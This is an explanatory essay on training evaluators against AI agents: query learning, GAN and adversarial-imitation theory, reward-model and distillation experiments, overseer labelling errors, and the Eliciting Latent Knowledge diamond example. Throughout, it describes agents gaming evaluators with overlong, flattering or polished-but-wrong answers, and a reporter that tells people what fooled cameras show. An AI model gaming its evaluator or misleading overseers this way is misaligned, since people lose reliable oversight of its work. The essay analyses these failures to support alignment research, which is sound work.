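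In one illustration, world number i consists of the multiples of i, and Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly write that no detector exists for this list of worlds. A learner can name the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen so far. Once the smallest number in the true set has appeared, that answer is right and stays right, so by their theorem a detector exists too. The learner succeeds because it always prefers the smallest set that fits the examples. This preference helps when a learner sees only good examples, since the set of all numbers fits any sequence of them.

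If false statements also arrive, labelled as false, a detector exists for every countable list of worlds. It reports "no hallucination" until it receives a false statement that the language model would produce, then permanently reports hallucination. The proof assumes that every possible statement eventually arrives with the correct label, and it sets no limit on how long the detector may be wrong in the meantime. The detector never uses the true statements. A language model that produced nothing would pass, because the test checks only for false output.

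### The one question an agent answers

An agent trained against an evaluator runs a similarly one-sided test. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) worked out what a learner can achieve if it may ask questions about its current guess instead of waiting for examples. Four of Angluin's six types of question matter here and are listed below in terms of evaluators.

| Query | Question | What comes back with a "no" |
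|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is this output good? | nothing more |
| Subset | Is everything that the evaluator accepts good? | a false acceptance |
| Superset | Does the evaluator accept everything good? | a false rejection |
| Equivalence | Is the evaluator right about every output? | an error of either type |

An agent that seeks undeserved approval answers only the subset query, which asks whether the evaluator accepts anything bad. It does not reveal false rejections, because training steers it away from whatever the evaluator rejects. It may also fail to find something bad that the evaluator accepts, whereas a subset query in Angluin's model always returns a counterexample if one exists.

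If there are finitely many candidate evaluators, the number of corrections is bounded. Suppose N evaluators fit the examples, including the intended one, and the developers always use one that still fits. Each counterexample rules out the current evaluator, because that evaluator accepted the bad output, and it may rule out others. It never rules out the intended evaluator, because the labels are right. So there can be at most N − 1 counterexamples. Training may still end with a different evaluator from the intended one, because the corrections stop as soon as the current evaluator accepts nothing bad, however many rivals are left.

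The bound can be exact. In one of Angluin's cases, only one binary string of length n is good, and each candidate accepts a different string and rejects all others. With ten digits there are 1,024 candidates. Each false acceptance rules out only one candidate, so the learner needs 1,023 corrections in the worst case. A single false rejection would identify the right candidate, because only the good string can be falsely rejected.

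Angluin also describes a much faster method, in which the evaluator accepts whatever more than half of the candidates that still fit would accept. Each error then rules out at least half of them, so a million candidates need at most 20 corrections. However, the method relies on equivalence queries, so it needs corrections for false rejections as well as false acceptances.

### Two defaults in the eight-answer example

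In the example of the eight kinds of answer, people had labelled three kinds, and 32 evaluators fitted the labels. People want correct answers, so three of the five unlabelled kinds are bad: incorrect answers that are sourced, polished, or both. If the agent produces all three and people label them bad, two kinds remain unlabelled and only four of the 32 evaluators still fit.

| Evaluator that still fits | Correct and polished, no source | Correct only |
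|---|---|---|
| Accept if correct | accept | accept |
| Accept if correct and sourced | reject | reject |
| Accept if correct and either sourced or polished | accept | reject |
| Accept if correct, unless polished without a source | reject | accept |

All four evaluators reject every incorrect answer, so no agent, however capable, can fool them, and adversarial training would end if it reached any of them. Three of them also reject good answers, and the agent's counterexamples cannot correct that error.

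How the evaluator treats unlabelled cases determines which of the four the process reaches. A strict evaluator accepts only the kinds of answer that people have accepted, which here means correct answers with a source. It starts with no false acceptances, so the agent finds no counterexamples, the developers add no labels, and training ends with the wrong evaluator in use and all 32 still fitting the labels. A lenient evaluator accepts every kind that the labels have not ruled out, so it starts by accepting seven of the eight. The agent finds the three bad kinds, and the evaluator stops accepting them one by one until its rule is exactly "accept if correct".

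Angluin's fast method would fail here for the same reason as the strict evaluator. The 32 candidates split evenly on every unlabelled kind of answer, so a majority vote accepts only correct, sourced answers. Two examples of answers it wrongly rejects would correct it, but the agent can't supply them.

The default can follow from the form of the learner's rule, without being a deliberate choice. Angluin describes a learner that starts with every requirement it can express, including contradictory ones, and deletes those that some good answer fails to meet. In the eight-answer example, the two good kinds of answer leave the requirements "correct" and "sourced", which is the strict evaluator's rule. All of this learner's errors are false rejections. The opposite learner keeps a list of sufficient grounds for acceptance and deletes any ground that some bad answer meets. After the first three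 labels, its rule is "accept if correct, sourced or polished". An incorrect answer with sources and polish then removes two grounds and leaves "accept if correct". This learner errs only by accepting bad answers, so an agent can provide every correction it needs.

Both styles are common in practice. According to *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, many learning algorithms start from overly general models and gradually shrink them, while others start from specific models and expand them. *The Value of Finite Observation in Positive-Data Learning of Multiple Context-Free Languages* (2026) defines a characteristic sample, for good examples, as a finite set that makes the learner's answer right, whatever further examples of the target it sees. If we extend this definition to labelled answers, the lenient evaluator's characteristic sample consists of the three kinds of bad answer, all of which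 an agent might produce to win approval. The strict evaluator's consists of the two kinds of good answer that lack a source.

### How far a correction spreads

The lenient evaluator in this example is a lookup table, so correcting its judgment of one kind of answer doesn't change how it judges any other. That is practical with eight kinds of answer, but with 20 yes-or-no features, over half a million kinds are incorrect, and the agent would have to exhibit nearly all of them. Any usable evaluator therefore has to extend each correction to similar cases, and it can extend a correction too far.

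The order in which the agent finds counterexamples can determine whether training produces the intended evaluator, even when the learner and the labelling policy stay the same. Suppose the evaluator starts out lenient, and each counterexample makes it reject both that kind of answer and every unlabelled kind that differs from it in a single quality. If the agent first submits an incorrect answer that is sourced and polished, the evaluator rejects that kind and also the two kinds that are only sourced or only polished. This one correction produces the intended evaluator. If the agent instead starts with an answer that is only polished, the evaluator also rejects correct, polished answers without a source, which are good. The agent next succeeds with an answer that is only sourced, and the process ends with the evaluator still rejecting those good answers.

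Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a technique for generating programs automatically, relies on corrections of this type. A synthesiser proposes a program, a verifier looks for a case that the program gets wrong, and the synthesiser proposes another program that avoids the error. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) analysed a version whose verifier, like the agent, reports only what the candidate program wrongly accepts. If there are finitely many candidates, this version always ends with the correct program. But the synthesiser also receives a stream of good examples that eventually includes every good case, which corrects its false rejections. An oversight league has a fixed set of good examples and so has no such stream. The verifier in program synthesis also works from a formal specification and finds an error if there is one. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis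 via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) list the explicit specification and the assumption of correct labels among the main differences from ordinary machine learning.

In one of their examples, four corrections are enough to settle infinitely many cases. The good cases are the points with whole-number coordinates between −1 and 1, and the candidates are all possible rectangles. The learner begins by accepting every point on the grid. Four bad points, (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), together with the good examples, then fix the four sides. This works because the learner knows beforehand that the answer is a rectangle, but nobody has comparable knowledge about the shape of human preferences.

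Jha and Seshia proved that a verifier which always returns the smallest counterexample, which in this example is the one closest to the boundary, does not increase the range of problems the learner can solve. Their proof does not cover how quickly the learner solves them. They also considered a verifier that returns only counterexamples smaller than some good example already seen. If the good cases are all the numbers below some limit, every error is larger than every good example, so this verifier never reports anything. The restriction helps learners with bounded memory on some problems and hurts them on others, but it only hurts learners that keep all their examples, as happens when developers retrain on old and new labels together. Developers often penalise an agent for moving far from its original behaviour, which may hide errors in a similar way. An agent held to letters of ordinary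 length will never reveal that the evaluator would accept a letter of 10,000 words.

Experiments on image classifiers show the effects of spreading a correction by a crude rule. In standard adversarial training, for example, a classifier learns to answer "3" for slightly altered pictures of a handwritten 3 as well. Nobody looks at the altered pictures, on the assumption that a change within the permitted limit can't turn a 3 into another digit.

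Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter which digit people see in pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their program moved each picture towards the nearest picture of a different digit, and one of the researchers also altered some by hand. Forty people then classified the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of those altered by hand.

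The researchers then tested classifiers on those of the program's pictures in which people saw a new digit. An ordinary classifier agreed with people 51% of the time. Five hardened classifiers, some of them hardened against other types of change, agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Another classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test pictures, it would keep its correct answer under any change within the 0.4 limit. On all 100 of the program's pictures, this classifier gave the original digit 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures, agreement fell to 12%. The proof is correct, and the classifier's answers were as stable as it guarantees, but they stayed the same in cases where they should have changed.

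Wrong labels may explain some of this damage, because adversarial training with a large limit can teach a classifier to call a picture of a 5 a "3", but they are unlikely to be the whole cause. Classifiers trained with limits of 0.1 or less already agreed with people less than the ordinary classifier did, and changes that small would rarely turn one digit into another. The classifiers had learned to ignore changes in general, including changes larger than any in their training.

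For the question "is this a 3?", hardening a classifier removes false rejections of altered 3s but adds false acceptances of 5s. Agent pressure on an evaluator works in the opposite direction, removing false acceptances, so the corresponding worry is that the evaluator learns to reject too much. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a similarity measure that always placed pictures of the same digit closer together than pictures of different digits would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. There is therefore no easy general rule for how far a label should spread. Rotating and shifting the pictures during training, which teaches the classifier to ignore some changes that don't matter, raised its agreement with people. When the limit on alterations was large, however, it still agreed with people less than an ordinary classifier did. These results come from tiny greyscale pictures,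 chosen because classifiers could not yet withstand sizeable changes to anything more complicated, and the effect in evaluators of text could be larger or smaller.

### Where corrections run out

Even a lenient evaluator that generalises sensibly depends on the agent to produce the bad answers it wrongly accepts, and the agent has no reason to find them all. After one or two corrections to the evaluator, the agent may settle on correct, sourced answers because they score as well as any others. The evaluator will then go on accepting answers that are polished but incorrect. This does no harm while that agent is in use, but the next agent may find such answers easier to produce than correct ones.

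Random checks can cover part of the gap. Angluin showed how to replace the question "is the evaluator right about every output?" with a random sample of labelled cases. If the evaluator is wrong on more than a share ε of cases, the chance that q randomly drawn cases reveal no error is less than (1 − ε)^q. For an error rate of 1%, 300 cases bring that chance below 5%. Unlike the agent, such a sample can expose false rejections, as long as it includes outputs that the evaluator turned down. The guarantee covers only the distribution from which the cases were drawn, and an agent moves away from that distribution during training. Developers can also look for outputs on which evaluators that fit the existing labels disagree, because labelling those outputs helps most in choosing between the evaluators.

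Corrections can also fail because the learner cannot represent what people want. Suppose people want answers that are both correct and sourced, but the learner keeps a list of properties and accepts any answer that has at least one of them. The agent submits an answer that is only correct, one that is only sourced and one that is only polished. Each is bad, so the learner deletes all three properties and then rejects everything, including the good examples it started with. Every label was right, but no evaluator this learner can represent fits them all. A neural network can represent far more evaluators and would probably settle on some compromise, but right labels would not determine where its errors fell.

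With infinitely many candidates, the bound of N − 1 corrections no longer applies, and Jha and Seshia note that synthesis may never end. Imagine an evaluator that overrates flattery and can respond to a counterexample only by banning the exact phrase in it. People dislike empty flattery however it is worded. The agent flatters, the developers label the output as bad and retrain the evaluator, and the agent changes a word. Each correction is right and rules out infinitely many evaluators, but the agent can always find another flattering phrase that hasn't been banned.

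## When everything the agent produces counts as a bad example

An oversight league has nobody to label the agent's outputs, so everything the agent writes counts as bad. Developers can therefore get as many bad examples as they want without labeling any. But the label is wrong whenever the agent writes something good, and a wrong label can rule out the intended evaluator. In the eight-answer example, people want correct answers. If the agent gives a correct answer without a source, it is labeled bad, and "accept if correct" no longer fits the labels. If the agent gives a correct answer with a source, the same kind of answer is labeled both good and bad, so no evaluator fits.

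Training can continue despite this, because a neural network can output a probability instead of a verdict. The theory of generative adversarial networks (GANs) shows what that probability would be under ideal conditions.

### What the evaluator learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. Another, the discriminator, receives both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. The generator learns to raise that estimate for its own images. In an oversight league, the agent corresponds to the generator, the evaluator to the discriminator, and the good examples to the real images.

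Let p(x) be the frequency of x among the good examples and q(x) its frequency among the agent's outputs. The discriminator sees equal numbers of both. Its output D(x) is the probability that x is a good example, and training maximises the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the true origin. Each x contributes

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

A small increase in D(x) raises the first term at the rate p(x)/D(x) and lowers the second at the rate q(x)/(1 − D(x)). At the best value these rates are equal, which gives

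D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

If x makes up 0.3 of the good examples and 0.1 of the agent's outputs, D(x) is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Among 100 good examples and 100 of the agent's outputs, x appears 40 times, and 30 of those are good examples.

The table applies the formula to four kinds of hospital letter.

| Kind of letter | Share of good examples | Share of agent's letters | Evaluator's score | Score once the agent matches the examples |
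|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and formal | 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Complete and friendly | 60% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Complete, with a diagram | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No diagnosis | 0% | 40% | 0 | not determined |

The evaluator has learned to tell the agent's letters from the examples, which is different from learning what people want. It is right to reject letters without a diagnosis, but it scores formal letters highest only because the agent writes too few of them, regardless of which kind patients prefer. A letter better than any of the examples would score 0 because none of them resemble it.

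The Bradley–Terry loss, the usual loss for reward models, leads to the same ranking. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the best score under this loss is log(p(x)/q(x)) plus a constant for each question.

Resemblance to a good source may still be a fair guide to quality, but not in every setting. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranked a student model's answers by how strongly a teacher model favoured them. The answers the teacher favoured more were more often correct in one setting but less often correct in another. The teacher scored the answers directly, without a discriminator, so the mismatch did not come from a badly trained evaluator.

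As the agent improves, more of the labels are wrong. In the table, 60% of the agent's first letters are complete, but the rule labels them all bad. Once the agent matches the examples, all its letters are good, and the rule still labels them all bad. Each kind of letter then appears equally often with either label, so the evaluator scores them all 0.5, and its scores no longer show which of two letters is better. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this outcome is the only solution of the game if both networks can represent any function.

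The score of a letter without a diagnosis is undetermined at that point, because neither the examples nor the agent's current letters include one.

Keeping the old bad examples, as an oversight league does, partly solves this. If the agent's first letters permanently make up half of the bad examples, the same formula shows that the contest balances when the agent writes 38% formal letters, 56% friendly ones and 6% with a diagram. The evaluator then scores all three kinds 0.56 and letters without a diagnosis 0, so it still rejects the old mistake but cannot rank the good letters. The agent also writes more formal letters than the examples contain, to make up for the shortage in its early work.

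The formula assumes that the evaluator knows the true frequencies, but a real one has only a finite sample, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out. If the developers have 500 good letters, almost any new letter will differ from all of them. An evaluator that treated each distinct letter as its own kind would accept the 500 originals and reject everything else. To avoid this, an evaluator must treat some new letters as similar to the originals, but the labels do not show which similarities matter.

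### When a reward can be recovered

Robotics researchers ran into the uninformative end point early, because they often want to know what an expert was aiming for as well as to copy the expert. Ho and Ermon (2016) addressed copying in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The standard approach was to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour and then train an agent on it. Ho and Ermon proved that, apart from the effect of any restrictions on the reward function, this amounts to making the agent visit the same situations and take the same actions as often as the expert does. They therefore trained the agent to match those frequencies directly, against a discriminator that learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's.

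The method copies well, but the discriminator is useless afterwards. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that it ends at 0.5 for every situation and action. Their remedy uses the fact that the developers know how likely the agent is to take each action. They fix the discriminator's form as

D(s, a) = e^f(s, a) / (e^f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

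where π(a|s) is the agent's probability of taking action a in state s and f is the part that the network learns. When the agent matches the expert, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but that now requires e^f to equal the expert's probability. If the expert turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, f is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. The discriminator's output carries no information, but f does.

This f still describes the expert's habits in one environment. It rewards turning left even after someone has blocked the left-hand path. The cause is potential shaping, the ambiguity in which reward moves from one step to another without changing the best behaviour. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g(s) that depends only on the state and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. They proved that g equals the true reward, up to a constant,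 under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, not on the action.
- An action in a given state always has the same result.
- A chain links any two states, such that each neighbouring pair in the chain can follow in one step from some common state.
- The expert's behaviour is optimal under a model in which better actions are exponentially more likely, and training reaches its optimum.

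In a small artificial environment with 16 states, the method recovered the true reward. When Fu and colleagues changed the effects of the actions, an agent trained on the recovered reward behaved optimally. A reward that could also depend on the action led to behaviour only slightly better than chance.

They also ran a harder test with a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards. They shrank and disabled its two front legs, then trained a new agent on the reward learned from the intact robot. The new agent turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. An agent that imitated the intact robot using Ho and Ermon's method scored −58.8, and one trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The recovered reward was therefore useful but much less effective than the true one. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the robot and its surroundings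 stay the same. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, the restricted version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version 1,839.8.

The condition on the expert is the hardest to meet for an evaluator of letters. If writing a letter counts as a single action, f ends up as the logarithm of the letter's frequency among the good examples, so the most common kind of letter gets the highest reward. This reward would reflect people's preferences only if letter writers produced better letters exponentially more often. Developers who choose good letters as examples have no reason to pick them in those proportions.

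### Whether the contest settles

Training would never reach the end point if the agent always switched to the highest-scoring kind of letter. With the first scores in the table, it would write only formal letters. If the evaluator then learned only from the agent's current letters, the score for formal letters would fall to 0.3/1.3 = 0.23 and the score for friendly ones would rise to 1. The agent would then switch to friendly letters, their score would fall, and the score for formal letters would return to 1.

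Small, gradual changes do not necessarily prevent this. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) analysed a contest in which each player has a single adjustable number. Suppose every good example is a letter exactly one page long. The agent's number θ is how many pages too long its letters are, and is negative if they are too short. The evaluator's number w is the score it adds per extra page.

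Suppose the agent's letters start one page too long (θ = 1) and the evaluator starts neutral (w = 0). The evaluator learns that extra length is bad, w becomes negative, and the agent shortens its letters. While they are still too long, w keeps falling. When the letters reach exactly one page, the evaluator's bias towards short letters is strongest, so the agent overshoots and writes letters that are too short. The evaluator then reverses its bias, and the agent overshoots in the other direction.

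If θ and w change continuously, θ² + w² stays constant, so the players circle the solution forever. If they update simultaneously in discrete steps, they spiral outwards, however small the steps. When Mescheder and colleagues let the players take turns, the players circled without settling.

A penalty on w² stops the circling by pulling the evaluator back towards neutrality. The evaluator's bias has then weakened by the time the agent reaches the right length, so the loops shrink. For larger networks, the equivalent is a penalty on how steeply the score changes around the good examples. Adding random noise to the examples has a similar effect on the small contest. Mescheder and colleagues proved that a contest with the penalty settles if it starts close enough to the solution, if the agent can reproduce the examples exactly, and if the evaluator can detect any departure from them. They also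 used the penalty to train image generators that had otherwise collapsed into producing too little variety.

A popular penalty that pushes the steepness towards a fixed value above zero often works well in practice, but it leaves the one-number contest circling. The penalties that make the contest settle do so by flattening the evaluator's scores. In the letter example, w ends at zero, so the final evaluator gives a ten-page letter the same score as any other. An evaluator may therefore be stable because it no longer distinguishes good from bad, at least near the examples.

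Training against past opponents, which Bricman proposed for the oversight league, slows the swings in another way. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher, whose answers are the good examples, gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and a second kind 20% of the time, while the agent currently does the reverse. If all the bad examples were the agent's current answers, the evaluator would score the first kind log 16, or 2.77 points, above the second. If half the bad examples come from earlier versions of the agent, which gave each kind 50% of the time, the gap falls to 2.01. The evaluator still ranks the first kind higher, but it reacts less to the agent's latest change.

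### The evidence from image generators

Bricman's analogy with GANs gives some support to both sides. GANs produced images far closer to real photographs than to random noise, although nobody can write down a formula for a realistic photograph. But the images still contained visible artefacts, and Bricman did not know how GANs compared with models that learn from real images alone.

Image diffusion models show that adversarial training isn't necessary for learning a complicated target from examples. In training, developers add noise to real images and the network learns to remove it, with no opponent and no bad examples. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. In 2021, over a year before Bricman's proposal, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI reported that diffusion models beat the best GANs on standard measures of image quality. Diffusion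 and related methods have since replaced GANs in most image generation, though some of these systems still include adversarial training, using a discriminator to sharpen details or reduce the number of steps.

The analogy has a more basic weakness, because a GAN's realistic images come from the generator. The discriminator is no longer needed after training, and in the ideal case it ends up giving every image a 0.5 probability of being real. An oversight league instead needs an evaluator that developers can rely on for new cases and stronger agents. The success of GANs is evidence that a contest can teach an agent to imitate, but we can infer little from it about the quality of the resulting evaluator.

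### Language models

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2023) were among the first to try the rule on a chatbot's reward model, in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*. They used answers from GPT-4 as the good examples and answers from Alpaca, a much smaller model, as the bad ones. They also kept ordinary human comparisons in the training data and gave them ten times the weight, so the evaluator did not depend on the adversarial examples alone.

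After one round, the reward model agreed with people on 64.17% of new comparisons, up from 63.04%. A control model trained further on the human comparisons alone reached 63.53%, so the adversarial examples added about 0.6 percentage points. The reward model's predicted probabilities became less reliable. Their average gap from the actual frequencies rose from 0.019 to 0.064, though much of this increase also occurred in the control model.

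Cheng and colleagues then used the reward models to pick answers for the agent to learn from, over three rounds. A separate reward model trained on more human data scored the results.

| Reward model | Agent's score, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.546 | 1.896 | 2.106 |
| Retrained each round from the original version | 1.610 | 1.975 | 2.204 |
| Retrained each round from the previous version | 1.610 | 2.008 | 1.947 |

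Continuous retraining worked best in the second round and worst in the third. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Ordinary accuracy did not predict the drop. In the third round, the continuously retrained model agreed with people on 64.23% of new comparisons, slightly more than the 64.04% for the model that produced the best agent.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used no human comparisons. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher. Here the student is the agent and the teacher is GPT-5-Chat, whose developers let others see only its text. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student learns to write answers that the discriminator scores highly.

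Ye and colleagues compared this discriminator with a frozen one, which they trained on the outputs of a fixed student and then left unchanged while the student trained against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the frozen discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words), although the teacher's answers averaged 329. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps. This is good evidence that retraining can stop an agent from exploiting a flaw to such an extreme. Very long answers are easy to tell from the teacher's, so the rule corrects that error quickly.

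Smaller errors may have remained. Ye and colleagues suggest that their method preserves the student's original answer lengths, but the largest student's answers grew from 322 to 439 tokens, moving away from the teacher's average. They also chose which version of each student to report partly by answer length, which would hide some failures. The scores came from GPT-4o, which may favour longer answers, though human judges also preferred the adversarially trained students in most comparisons.

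A stronger evaluator did not help. When Ye and colleagues replaced a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one, the score of their 3-billion-parameter student fell from 48.9 to 47.8. They concluded that the two models need to be balanced. This is a problem for an oversight league, which depends on keeping the evaluator ahead of the agent.

Ye and colleagues also trained other students to copy the teacher's answers with no bad examples, which provides a version of the comparison Bricman wanted. Soon afterwards, *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a method that uses bad examples without a contest. They collected the student's answers once, before training, and paired each with the teacher's answer to the same question. They then trained the student to favour the teacher's answer, with no separate evaluator. The table gives scores on ordinary chat questions.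 A score of 50 means as good as GPT-4o's reference answers, and the teacher scores 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Copying good examples only | Adversarial training | Fixed bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
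| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Adversarial training beat copying by 0.5 to 1.6 points here. When Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with other judges, its average advantage ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points. But the fixed bad examples matched or beat adversarial training in 15 of 16 tests, and training with them took about 4 hours instead of 40. Chen and colleagues took the adversarial scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the method, so small differences may not be meaningful.

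Scores fell by about 1 to 2 points when Chen and colleagues replaced the student's own answers, used as bad examples, with another model's answers or deliberately poor ones. An agent's own mistakes are therefore useful training material, as the oversight league assumes, but most of the benefit seems to come from the first batch.

Ma and colleagues kept training the evaluator against the student, but drew half of each batch of bad examples from the student's recent past answers. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over training on current answers alone. In the one run they examined closely, it also made the evaluator more stable. The evaluator preferred the student's answer to the teacher's more than half the time at six checks without past answers, but at only one check with them. Even the version without past answers picked out the teacher's answer 89.4% of the time on average.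 The figure would be 50% at the ideal end point, so both versions were still far from it when training stopped.

In these distillation experiments, the researchers measured how good the student became but did not check whether the discriminator agreed with people about new answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about the evaluator. Among these language-model experiments, only Cheng and colleagues' included that check, and their evaluator also learned from human comparisons.

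Chen and colleagues also tested replacing the original bad answers with new ones from the partly trained student, after either 100 or 200 training steps. The smaller Qwen student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5 with the earlier replacement and to 47.8 with the later one. The smaller Llama student's fell from 49.1 to 48.1 and 47.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that the student learned less because its newer answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. They expect the same problem with larger students, whose answers may be as good as the teacher's from the start, and recommend their method only for small ones. An oversight league would face this problem with any agent that came to write as well as the people who supplied its good examples.

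## When an overseer labels the agent's outputs

If an overseer reads and labels the agent's letters, the good ones no longer count as bad. The evaluator can then keep learning even from an agent that writes as well as the people who supplied the good examples. But it learns the overseer's judgements, including the mistaken ones.

Suppose, in the eight-answer example, that people want correct answers but the overseer can't spot an error in an answer that is both sourced and polished. The agent submits an incorrect answer of that kind, and the overseer labels it good. This label rules out the intended evaluator, "accept if correct", which a correct label can never do. The evaluator that agrees with this overseer on every answer accepts an answer if it is correct, or if it is both sourced and polished. Once training produces this evaluator, the agent can keep submitting incorrect answers that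 are sourced and polished, and the evaluator will not change.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors mostly cancel out when many people judge the same letter, but errors that most people share do not. If each person has a 30% chance of misjudging any letter, independently of everyone else, a majority of 25 people will be right 98% of the time, and a larger group will do better still. But if 70% of people overlook a wrong dose when the letter is fluent, a majority of 25 will accept such a letter 98% of the time, and a larger group will accept it even more often.

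An evaluator trained on labels tends to learn the majority label for similar outputs. Let e(x) be the share of wrong labels for outputs like x. With enough labels and a flexible enough network, the evaluator's estimate of the probability that x is good approaches 1 − e(x) if x is good and e(x) if x is bad. If e(x) is below one half everywhere, the estimate falls on the correct side of one half for every output. Where e(x) is above one half, more labels only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong verdict.

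After training, the agent's remaining errors are then the ones that the overseer misses. For example, an untrained agent might write 50 good letters, 40 with mistakes the overseer catches, and 10 with mistakes it misses. If training eliminates the 40 and the agent keeps writing the other two kinds in the same proportion, bad letters fall from a half to a sixth of the total. But the overseer used to catch four in five bad letters and now catches none. If misleading letters are easier to write than good ones, the share of bad letters can rise again without anyone noticing.

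In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of their ratings includes those errors, so a system that learns human feedback accurately ends up with a distorted version of human preferences. Yudkowsky adds that perfectly maximising the rewards that raters assign would kill them.

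The first part of this argument is nearly true by definition. The conclusion about killing people requires a far more powerful agent than any in the experiments described below, and Yudkowsky offers no experimental evidence for it. The argument also applies only if the learner has picked up the raters' errors, which it may not have done if its data was limited.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, works through the hardest version of the problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a proposed series of actions. The system then looks for actions whose predicted video people would like.

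Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief replace it with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. People can't follow the actions; they see only the video. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent somewhere in its calculations that the camera would be showing a fake.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. This training could produce either of two quite different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms and gives the true answer. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone, and gives that answer.

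| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | empty stand | no | no | no |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | diamond | no | yes | yes |

If the developers leave cases like the last one out of training, both reporters fit every label. If the developers include such cases, people label them "yes" and only the human simulator fits those labels. No label from the same people can be evidence for the direct translator, because the two reporters differ only where those people are wrong. An evaluator that accepts a plan whenever the reporter answers "yes" has the same defect.

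Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or a different reporter. But they reject any training strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure, however unlikely. They chose this standard because a strategy that works on today's systems may stop working soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another.

Some remedies improve the labels. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result, since they would know if they had tampered with a camera. But a reporter could fit those labels by simulating a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows.

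The developers could then use AI assistants to teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and work as well as possible. Their counterexample is that training a network to predict may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science. For instance, a system that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. With the same resources, the predictor would contain knowledge that even well-assisted people lack, and a reporter that simulated the best-informed assisted person would fit every label.

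Other remedies keep the labels unchanged and penalise the human simulator for its structure. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to ours, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. This can fail when the predictor is very large. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, the definition of "diamond" in terms of atoms may be longer than the whole model of human reasoning, which doesn't grow with the predictor.

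A penalty on computing time looks better, because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has made, while the simulator has to make its own. The penalty fails if the training cases are easy enough for the simulator to make those inferences with little computation. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones and left open whether a cleverly chosen set of cases could overcome it.

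The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for further ideas. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds like those in the first and last rows of the table. The camera shows the same thing in both worlds, so the human simulator must answer the same way in both. The proposal would reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. But a reporter could also tell the two worlds apart by something irrelevant, such as which machines had moved, so different answers would not prove that they were about the diamond.

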